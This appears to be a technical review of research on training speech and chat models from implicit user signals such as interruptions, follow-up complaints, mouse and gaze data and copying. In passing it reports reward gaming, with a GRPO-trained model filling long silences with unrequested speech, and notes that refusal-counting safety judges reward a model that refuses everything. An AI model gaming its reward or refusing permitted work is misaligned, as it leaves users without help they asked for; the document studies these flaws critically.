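A model can stop for more interruptions just by stopping at more sounds of any kind. Kyutai trained its Moshi model with GRPO on clips of human conversation. The rewards covered pauses, turn-taking, backchannels and interruptions, as well as content, which a language model scored. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) reports consistent improvements. But when Hu and colleagues tested the released version, it stopped for 59% of interruptions, up from 47%, and for 41% of backchannels, up from 27%. It stopped more readily but was no better at telling interruptions from backchannels. Ordinary GRPO caused a related problem in *ASPIRin* (2026), where the model responded faster but took over more often during pauses and backchannels.

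Hu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the way GRPO samples continuations. If a model has only a 2% chance of stopping when it should, there is a 72% chance that none of the continuations in a group of 16 stops. They then all get the same reward, every advantage $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from one of its worst mistakes.

Their alternative uses the model's own probabilities of stopping. If it makes $K$ decisions in the two seconds after the user speaks, and stops at decision $k$ with probability $p_k$ provided it hasn't stopped already, its overall chance of stopping is

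$$S = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)$$

Lychee-FD decides every 0.4 seconds, so it has five chances. If $p_k$ is 10% each time, $S$ is 41%. Training minimises $-\log S$ for an interruption and $-\log(1-S)$ for a backchannel. The loss is largest when the model is most confidently wrong, so it still learns from those cases.

The GRPO version of Lychee-FD also began talking during long silences, a behavior the reward did not measure. In one test, a user asked a question and then said nothing for 100 seconds. The original model broke the silence in one of 40 conversations. After ordinary GRPO, it did so in all 40 and talked for an average of 46 seconds, sometimes answering a question that nobody had asked. The reward was based only on the two seconds after an interjection, but GRPO had applied it to every decision in the continuation, including when to start speaking. Applying the reward only to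 decisions made while the model was speaking removed the problem. The model trained with the new method also stayed silent.

The comparison probably favors the new method somewhat. Hu and colleagues reused the new method's learning rate for GRPO without tuning it, and GRPO trained on far fewer different clips because it generated 16 continuations for each.

### Asking people when an assistant should speak

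Recordings show when people spoke to each other, which may not be when they would want an assistant to speak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXGEN*, asked 248 people in the United States and Britain directly. Participants saw a user's words piece by piece and chose, at each possible break, whether an AI assistant should keep listening, give a backchannel or take the turn. Five people judged each sample, and the team kept the spread of their answers instead of reducing it to a majority vote.

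The preferred timing depended on the situation. In competitive conversations, such as negotiation, participants had the assistant take the turn about 6 percentage points more often and backchannel about 5 points less often than in cooperative ones, such as tutoring. A reward with one ideal delay for every conversation would miss this difference.

The team fine-tuned language models to predict these judgements. Models trained on 240 judged utterances did better on average than models trained on 2,400 human phone conversations, at all three sizes tested. The models trained on judgements had an advantage because their training data had the same form as the test. Even so, the result suggests that imitating human conversations may be a poor substitute for asking people what they want from an assistant.

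Kim and colleagues then used the predictions to generate synthetic conversations and trained PersonaPlex on them. Listeners rated the naturalness of its turn-taking at 3.69 out of 5, up from 3.56, a small but statistically significant gain. The original participants judged written text, so their choices couldn't reflect a rising pitch or a long hesitation. Their judgements are also explicit feedback from people who were not using the assistant.

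### What companies disclose

None of these papers reports using user interruptions or prosody directly as a reward for answer quality. Amazon came closer in 2020 with Alexa. Interruptions could help flag failures, but the corrections came from rephrased requests.

Companies with popular voice products may be doing more than they publish. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial training data as "largely undisclosed". According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime with GRPO to use tools, and also trained it on whether and when to speak or act. It is unclear from this description whether any of the training signal came from customers' reactions.

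Privacy limits learning from tone more than learning from interruptions. Wu and colleagues deleted their users' audio but kept the timing of every word spoken by the users and Moshi, so they could still have found many of the moments when users talked over Moshi and checked what those users said next.

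## Do language models improve when trained on what users do next?

Text chatbots allow more direct tests than voice models, because the user's next message is already in words and researchers have large public collections of conversations. Most tests use two of these collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat holds more than a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare models.

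*UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind such training, which is that a message containing feedback should lead, on average, to a better answer than the previous answer. In individual cases the new answer can be worse, because the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user may be moving on to the next step or changing their goal.

### When a follow-up is feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use five types of feedback. The examples below are invented.

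| Type | Example after an answer about boiling eggs |
|---|---|
| Positive | "Perfect, thanks" |
| Rephrasing | "I mean soft-boiled, how many minutes?" |
| Pointing out a problem without a correction | "That can't be right" |
| Pointing out a problem with a correction | "No, I said a duck egg" |
| Asking for something the answer left out | "Starting in cold water or boiling?" |

Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even for the same collection of conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages. Of those that were not opening requests, about 38% gave feedback and 55% were new requests. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had another model classify 10,000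 follow-ups, and it labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.

Part of the gap comes from how the papers define feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest and label it positive. A user who reads about soft yolks and asks "and hard ones?" could therefore count as dissatisfied in one dataset and pleased in the other. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) is more cautious and first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict, which rules out silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort.

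Automatic detection adds more errors. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the logs. In conversations where people had labelled every message, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative, so many of the messages treated as complaints in the team's training data were probably not complaints.

### Training on corrected answers

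Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint often explains what was wrong. To test whether this explanation helps, Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement, one based only on the original request and the other based also on the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other.

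GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for testing. WildBench uses requests from real users, which are on average over five times as long as the MT-Bench questions. The team tested on 500 of these requests. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, but the scales differ.

| Model and source of the logs | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
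|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved scores in three of the four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below 26.0, its score before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to act on unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely. As in the duck egg example, training rewards the model for guessing what the request left out.

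Choosing training requests that had drawn complaints did not help much either. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers from the request alone, models trained on these requests did no better on WildBench than models trained on random ones.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* got a better result with a different method. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote unsatisfactory answers using the user's feedback, and was then trained with DPO to prefer each rewrite to the original. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, read a user's earlier conversations and predicted whether that user would prefer the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. It chose the trained model 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the rewrites had ignored the feedback and 32.5% before training. On two standard benchmarks, where the judge had no information about the user, using the feedback raised scores only slightly,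 from 34.7 to 35.2 on AlpacaEval and from 50.0 to 51.2 on Arena-Hard.

Most of the improvement depended on filtering. The team used a conventional reward model, trained on explicit preferences, to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, and also removed low-quality examples. Without the filter, training raised the user-based score by only 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

A small number of wrong labels can make a reward model much worse. Peng and colleagues trained one on 186,000 user reactions from WildChat. Among the negative reactions, they found about 572 in which the user had objected to a correct refusal, and they fixed those labels. Their smaller model then preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without the fix. The corrected labels made up about 0.3% of the data, but probably a large share of the examples about refusing.

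### Was the judge at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation fails to show this. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted an error into each answer, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. It did this four times per answer, using a different kind of error each time, and wrote a short complaint explaining how to fix each error. The researchers also collected 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

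Two models revised every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. A judge model then evaluated the revisions in two ways. In the first, it received the complaint and assessed whether the revision addressed the complaint. In the second, it received the request and both revisions but not the complaint, and chose the better revision or called a tie.

| Faulty answers and the model revising them | Problem solved without the complaint | Problem solved with it | Judge preferred the revision without | Judge preferred the revision with |
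|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

Complaints helped the models solve 9 to 32 percentage points more of the inserted problems. The paper reports 16 to 27 points for real complaints, although the rates in the table differ by 19 and 27. Yet in three of the four rows, the judge that hadn't seen the complaint preferred the revisions made without it.

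Some of those preferences may be fair, since both revisions often fixed the problem and the one made without the complaint may have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the 205 inserted errors that Gemini fixed only with the help of the complaint. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of these cases, but it picked the original answer over the faulty one more than 96% of the time when the inserted error was the only difference between them. It could evidently detect most errors, but often missed them when the answers also differed in wording and layout.

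The evidence from real complaints is weaker. A model that has read a complaint has an advantage on a test of whether it dealt with that complaint. That advantage is fair for inserted errors, where the right fix is known, but a real user can be mistaken. The judge's decisions also agreed well with a person's on inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so some of the real problems it counted as solved may not have been solved.

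The team also tried vaguer complaints about the inserted errors. Complaints that only described the problem raised the share of errors fixed by 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Complaints that only said the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points. An interruption without words is at best as informative as the vaguest of these complaints, which were always justified, while an interruption may not be.

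The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer that caused it, but didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues trained models on repaired answers and tested them on new requests. They had also seen signs of the judging problem. When a reward model compared replacement answers written with and without the complaint, but wasn't given the complaint itself, the answers that used it won 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When the reward model was given the complaint, they won 48% and 44% of the time. The missing complaint explains most of the gap between the two kinds of answer, but even when it was included, the answers that used it didn't win more often than the others.

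The two studies' different results are more likely due to how they selected complaints than to a biased judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of the real cases. They would discard a request for a vegan version from someone who had simply asked for a pasta recipe. Liu and colleagues did not filter feedback this way, so their models could learn one user's wishes as a rule for everyone. A biased judge is a poor explanation for the drop on WildBench because GPT-4 also judged MT-Bench, where training with complaints mostly raised the scores, and neither benchmark includes a complaint that the judge could have missed.

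### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without classifying them or writing new answers. Once a model has read the user's reply, it can often identify how its answer should have been different. The method uses this ability for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output under better conditions, here with the user's reply available.

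1. Take the conversation up to the user's request, $x$, the answer, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$.
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, a token being a word or part of a word.
3. Add $o$ to the prompt, described as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Train the model to give the second set of probabilities when it sees only $x$.

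Let $p_i$ be the probability of the answer's $i$-th token in step 2, and $q_i$ its probability in step 3. The training signal for that token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model at first gave a 60% probability to continuing after "YES", but only 6% with the complaint in its context. The signal for that continuation is $\log(0.06/0.6) \approx -2.3$, so training discourages it. "YES" itself can keep its probability, whereas a preference pair would have marked the whole answer as worse.

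An unrelated follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn almost nothing from it. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then for 27 × 4, and the signal was close to zero throughout the email. This matters because many follow-ups are new requests, but the evidence is a few illustrative examples. In some of them the signal was slightly positive, so a change of topic counted as mild approval.

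The main test used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations selected because they contain feedback. The team also trained one model on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Selected chats | Random chats | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Selected chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
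| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on every benchmark when trained on selected chats, though mostly by a point or two. Training it on random chats produced smaller gains, and its maths and coding score fell slightly. The smaller model improved a lot on general requests but got worse at maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved only a little.

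The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' answers. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Shuffling the follow-ups between conversations would be a useful further control. If the gains remained, they couldn't come from what users had said about particular answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method implicitly maximises the user's reward. They assume that users choose follow-ups by the same kind of exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues used for choices, and that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For a whole answer, averaged over possible follow-ups, the signal is then

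$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the follow-up probabilities add up to one. But $Z$ also depends on the answer. If an answer is worth 5 points more to the user whatever they say next, both terms rise by 5 and the signal doesn't change. Even under these assumptions, the method can miss a difference between a good answer and a bad one if it doesn't affect what the user writes.

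The method also quickly adapted the model to individual users in simulations. One simulated user preferred short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preference reversed, the model adapted to the new one. But another language model served as both the user and the judge, and as the user it was instructed to comment only on the preferences in its profile.

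Real users give less helpful feedback than simulated ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Feedback met all these conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real users. The gap hardly changed when they compared similar kinds of task.

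Li and colleagues also tested the self-distillation method on MemoryBench, which measures how well models learn from simulated feedback. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6, and lowered a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method raised the scores to 55.9 and 53.2. It splits each follow-up into requirements for any good answer, optional wishes, and content that is uninformative about the request. Only the requirements change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when to apply the optional wishes. In the real chats, 19% of the parts that Qwen3-8B extracted were requirements, 43% were optional and 38% were unusable. Treating every follow-up as a correction would therefore turn many optional wishes into defaults.

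Self-distillation can also reinforce a model's quirks, because the model is its own teacher. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studied training on tasks such as maths and coding, describes a model that ended up endlessly repeating a formatting command. Users may also try to manipulate a model that is trained on their conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

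### What the mouse and the eyes add

Users who read an answer and leave without writing a follow-up may still have scrolled through the text or lingered over it. Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 question-and-answer tasks from 59 online workers. The workers chose a topic they wanted to know more about, asked a chatbot at least three questions, and rated the answers. In 695 of the tasks they compared two answers side by side. The website logged mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second.

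People read the left answer faster than the right one. They focused on the opening words of the right answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left answer. These differences are a form of presentation bias, and a model trained on reading time in one layout might misjudge answers in another.

Mouse position correlated strongly with gaze position for medium and long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll down. The correlation was weak for short answers, so mouse position may provide little information about a short answer that fits on the screen.

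Chang and colleagues trained a random forest classifier to predict which answer the worker preferred. It used features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached in it, both of which tended to be greater for the preferred answer. They used the predictions as preference pairs to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

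| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the predictions | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The paper's headline results come from two classifiers. The one using mouse and gaze data had the best accuracy, 64%, while the one using mouse data without gaze produced the gain of 0.35. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse classifier's lead over text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the combined classifier's lead could be due to chance.

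The 64% is probably inflated, because the team picked its 50 features before splitting the data. Among many useless features, a few will match people's preferences by luck, and choosing on all the data favours those that also happen to match in the parts later held back for testing. Accuracy drops by about 3.5 points when the classifier keeps every feature. Part of that difference may be a real benefit of selection, because removing useless features can help a classifier trained on so few examples. Repeating the selection inside each training portion would show how much of the difference is real. The mouse-only and gaze-only figures have the same flaw, since both use features from the selected 50.

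That still leaves an advantage of about 5 points over text, but part of it may come from the experiment's design. Some features cover the whole session, including the time when workers marked their choice below the answers. Mouse movement towards that choice could have helped the classifier, but ordinary users don't mark a choice.

The flawed selection doesn't explain the gain of 0.35, because it can only bring the predictions closer to the workers' stated choices, and training on those choices directly produced a gain of just 0.11. It's odd that the predictions worked better than the choices themselves, but Chang and colleagues point out that the predictions came with a level of confidence, which their variant of DPO uses to give more weight to clear cases. The stated choices had no confidence level, so the team used a more standard version of DPO for them. Without a test that uses the same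 method for both, we can't separate the effect of the mouse data from that of the weighting.

The gain of 0.35 on a ten-point scale is also modest, and the scores came from GPT-4.1-mini rather than the users. In a small check on 30 prompts and one language model, human raters scored the version trained on mouse and gaze data 0.38 higher than the model before DPO. The version trained on text showed no improvement. Human raters did not score the mouse-only version.

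These classifiers also can't do the usual job of a reward model, because users would have to read each new batch of answers before the classifiers could score it. Most chatbots also show one answer at a time, and the signal was weaker for single answers. Mouse and gaze data predicted with 63% accuracy whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, but explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers.

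## Can the corrections made for clicks be carried over to conversations?

The examination model of clicks, which *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) also uses for recommender systems, accounts for users who didn't click on an item because they never saw it. In a conversation, users may also not react because they already have what they need. Someone who wants a web page has to click to get it, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg can hear the answer, like it and do nothing.

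| In a click log | In a conversation | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Examination: the user looked at the result | The user heard or read the passage | How much audio the assistant played, or how far the user scrolled |
| Position: the result's rank | Time into the answer | When the assistant spoke each word |
| Propensity: mostly the chance of looking | The chance that a satisfied user acts, for example by copying | Nothing directly |
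| The other results on the page | Usually nothing | – |

Speech resembles the cascade model of search, because a listener reaches the third sentence only after hearing the first two. But people don't take in everything they hear. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) warns that sighted users may process only the first few sentences and rely heavily on those. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) reports a possible bias towards the first and last results read aloud, depending on what the person needs to know.

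Chang and colleagues found that people paid most attention to the early part of a chatbot's answer, but that they quickly reached the end of a short answer and went back over it. Corrections for clicks in search use a single propensity for each position, meaning the probability that a person looks at it, which would fit such readers poorly.

### Why long answers get interrupted more

Suppose that each second, 3% of the people still listening stop the assistant for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a doorbell or a bus arriving. The chance that someone interrupts an answer lasting $n$ seconds is then

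$$P(\text{interrupted}) = 1 - 0.97^n$$

This comes to 14% for a 5-second answer, 26% for a 10-second answer and 46% for a 20-second answer. The 3% is invented, but it gives a plausible total. Lee and colleagues, who built the simulated user *SpokenUS*, cite an estimate that users barge in on up to 25% of responses, although some of those users are reacting to the answer.

If a developer gives one point for every answer that finishes without interruption, 5-second answers earn 0.86 on average and 20-second answers 0.54, even when they are equally good. A poor short answer can also score better than a flawless long one. If poor quality makes another 3% of the remaining listeners interrupt each second, a 5-second answer still earns 0.74. A model trained on this reward would learn to be brief even with users who need detail. False alarms, which made up 89% of the triggers that Lin and colleagues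 examined, add to the bias because a longer answer leaves more time for coughs and echoes to be mistaken for interruptions.

In *Digital assistant in a point of sales*, Lesiak, Wolny and colleagues (2024) recorded a similar pattern among real users. They put an animated robot on a screen in an Orange phone shop in Poland for three months. Customers held down a button to speak, and pressing it cut the robot off. They interrupted as many as 75% of utterances longer than 225 characters, and nobody listened to the end of one longer than 300 characters.

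Interruptions also had causes other than length. Customers almost always interrupted a 155-character instruction about the button that the robot often repeated. The sample was also small, since customers spoke in only 172 conversations. Nearly half of the logged customer utterances were empty because people struggled with the button, so some interruptions may have been accidental.

Video recommenders have the opposite bias when they use watch time as the reward, because a long video can accumulate more of it than a short one. *DVR* (2022) found that models trained this way exaggerated the effect and recommended almost no short videos. Users abandoned many of the recommended videos within two seconds. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, 2022) corrects for this by comparing a video's watch time with that of videos of similar length. The same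 comparison would make sense for spoken answers.

### Interruptions as censored data

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that these patients lived at least until then. Statisticians call such observations censored. Survival analysis uses this partial information without counting the patients as having died when the study ended.

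For a spoken answer, let $T$ be the time at which the answer itself would make the listener stop it. If a 5-second answer finishes without interruption, $T$ is more than 5 seconds. If the doorbell rings after 8 seconds, $T$ is more than 8. The standard estimate of the share of listeners who would last beyond time $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people still listening at the start of second $i$, and $d_i$ is the number who stop during that second because of the answer. People whose answer has finished, or who stop for an unrelated reason such as a doorbell, leave $n_i without adding to $d_i$. A 5-second answer is therefore not counted as having kept its listener for the 15 seconds after it ends.

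Even without knowing the causes, a developer can remove much of the length effect by counting interruptions per second of listening. In the example above, 1,000 answers of 5 seconds produce 141 interruptions in 4,709 seconds, and 1,000 answers of 20 seconds produce 456 in 15,207. The rate is 3% per second in both cases.

It is harder to separate the times people stop listening because the doorbell rings from the times they stop because the answer is dull. This requires a reliable label for each cause and the assumption that people interrupted by something else would otherwise have kept listening as long as everyone else. A bored listener may be quicker to answer a child's question, which would violate this assumption. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) points out that no statistical test can check this assumption.

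Suppose 1,000 people hear an answer. After 5 seconds, something unrelated to the answer interrupts 100 of them. After 10 seconds, 90 of the remaining 900 stop listening because of the answer. Without the interruptions, the answer would have driven away 10% of all listeners if the 100 were typical, 19% if all of them were about to give up on it, and 9% if none were. The log would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from it which percentage is right.

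*Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) traces the general result to Tsiatis, who showed in 1975 that such data can't determine how the two times are jointly distributed without further assumptions. Under certain conditions, researchers can get a unique joint distribution by assuming a mathematical form for the distribution of each time and for the link between them. But according to *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026), nobody can test the restrictions that make the results more informative.

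### What random lengths and orders would reveal

Medical studies avoid part of this problem by design. Patients typically join at random times and the study ends on a fixed date, so how long researchers follow a patient is unrelated to the patient's health. A developer could get a similar benefit by randomising the length of answers.

In ordinary logs, long answers tend to go to hard questions, and the people who ask those may be more patient or more confused than others. If the assistant instead gives a random half of the people who ask about eggs a 5-second answer and the other half a 20-second answer, the two groups should be alike, so any systematic difference in how often they interrupt or later rephrase the question is an effect of the version they heard. The experiment would still not show why a particular person interrupted, for example whether they were bored or their doorbell rang.

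Randomising the order would help separate the effect of what the assistant says from the effect of when it says it. Half of the users could hear about soft yolks first, and the other half about hard yolks. If interruptions cluster after the soft-yolk sentence in both versions, that sentence probably prompts them. If they cluster around the fourth second in both, time matters more. As in survival analysis, the comparison at each point should include only people who were still listening.

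In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. Sentences within one spoken answer are harder to shuffle, because an exception makes little sense before the rule.

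### How ImplicitRM separates liking from acting

Randomising answers wouldn't show how many satisfied users leave without copying anything. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to estimate this from the log. In their formula, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, a copy ($Y$) appears only if the user liked the answer ($Y^*$) and was disposed to act ($T$). The formula has no separate term for whether the user read the answer.

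The method divides responses into four hidden groups. Let $y$ be the model's current estimate of the chance that the user liked the answer, and $t$ its estimate of the chance that they would act.

| Hidden group | What the log shows | Probability if there was no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it and would act | Copy | 0 |
| Liked it but wouldn't act | No copy | $\dfrac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$ |
| Disliked it and would act | No copy | $\dfrac{(1-y)t}{1-yt}$ |
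| Disliked it and wouldn't act | No copy | $\dfrac{(1-y)(1-t)}{1-yt}$ |

A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small networks read that list, one to predict $y$ and the other to predict $t$. Training alternates between estimating the groups and improving the networks:

1. Both networks make predictions for a batch of answers.
2. The algorithm uses the predictions to calculate the group probabilities.
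3. Holding those probabilities fixed, it trains the liking network towards the combined probability of the two groups that liked the answer, and the acting network towards the combined probability of the two groups that would act.
4. It repeats the process with the updated networks.

For the liking network, the loss for one answer is

$$\ell_{\text{like}} = -w\log y - (1-w)\log(1-y), \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user copied} \\[4pt] \dfrac{y(1-t)}{1-yt} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

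If $y = 0.8$ and $t = 0.25$, there is a 75% chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. The naive method, which treats every uncopied answer as disliked, sets $w$ to 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from users' true preferences. In the example, users copy 20% of such answers, and the average of $w$ is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, which is the true share who liked them. But correct group probabilities require correct values of $y$ and $t$, which the training is meant to find.

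### The results, and where the copies came from

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated copies they made from three public datasets with explicit labels. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the average scores 0.

| Dataset and label | Naive | Plain IPS | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
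|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer, plain inverse propensity scoring (IPS) did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods expect explicit labels, so applying them here meant treating uncopied answers as disliked. Giving copied answers more weight doesn't fix the labels of answers that users liked but didn't copy.

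One of the team's own tests suggests that ImplicitRM's correction produced less than half of its improvement over the naive method on every dataset. They removed the group of users who liked an answer but wouldn't act, which sets $w$ to 0 for every uncopied answer and makes the liking network's loss identical to the naive one. Yet this version scored 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68 on the three datasets, far above the naive method. Unless the code differs from the description, something other than the correction, such as tuning, accounts for the rest of the improvement.

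The simulation also leaves out the problem that motivated the method, which is that people copy factual answers but seldom copy small talk. Wang and colleagues set the chance of acting from the label alone, at 100% for a liked answer and 50% for a disliked one. The 50% doesn't affect the log, because nobody in the simulation copies a disliked answer. They then randomly hid or restored copies to reach a chosen copy rate. As described, this gives every liked answer the same chance of being copied, whatever the prompt.

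The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models with GRPO. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether the language models' answers to harmful requests were safe.

| Safety benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, naive | Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | Qwen3-4B, naive | Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
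| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 88.3% | 80.9% | 89.7% |

These are sizeable gains, but the judge counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the models stayed helpful. It is also unclear why the correction should matter. If every liked answer is equally likely to be copied, the ideal naive reward is the true preference multiplied by a constant, and GRPO cancels that constant when it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

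The simulated users copied answers because the answers were harmless. A real person who asks for malware is more likely to copy working code than a refusal. ImplicitRM would count that copy as approval, which it probably is, and the reward model would learn to favour malware.

### One copy rate, many explanations

Suppose users copy 20% of the answers of a certain kind. They may like 80% of these answers and copy a quarter of the ones they like, or like 40% and copy half of the ones they like.

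| | Liking 0.8, acting 0.25 | Liking 0.4, acting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted copy rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of uncopied answers that users liked | 75% | 25% |
| Average target for the liking network | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both explanations fit the log, and ImplicitRM's training confirms whichever one it already has. If $yt$ matches the copy rate, the average target for the liking network is

$$yt + (1-yt)\,\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt} = yt + y(1-t) = y$$

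The network already predicts its target, so on average the update doesn't change it. This holds for any pair of values whose product is 0.2. The unbiasedness theorem is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds the true pair.

In the most extreme case, the liking network predicts that everyone likes everything, and the acting network accounts for all the variation in copying. The liking network's loss is then zero, but its reward is useless. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) warned of this in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, which used an earlier version of the same alternating method. They advise retraining the classifier with propensity weights after estimating the propensities.

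There is also a symmetry between the two networks. For an uncopied answer, the acting network's target is

$$v = \frac{t(1-y)}{1-yt}$$

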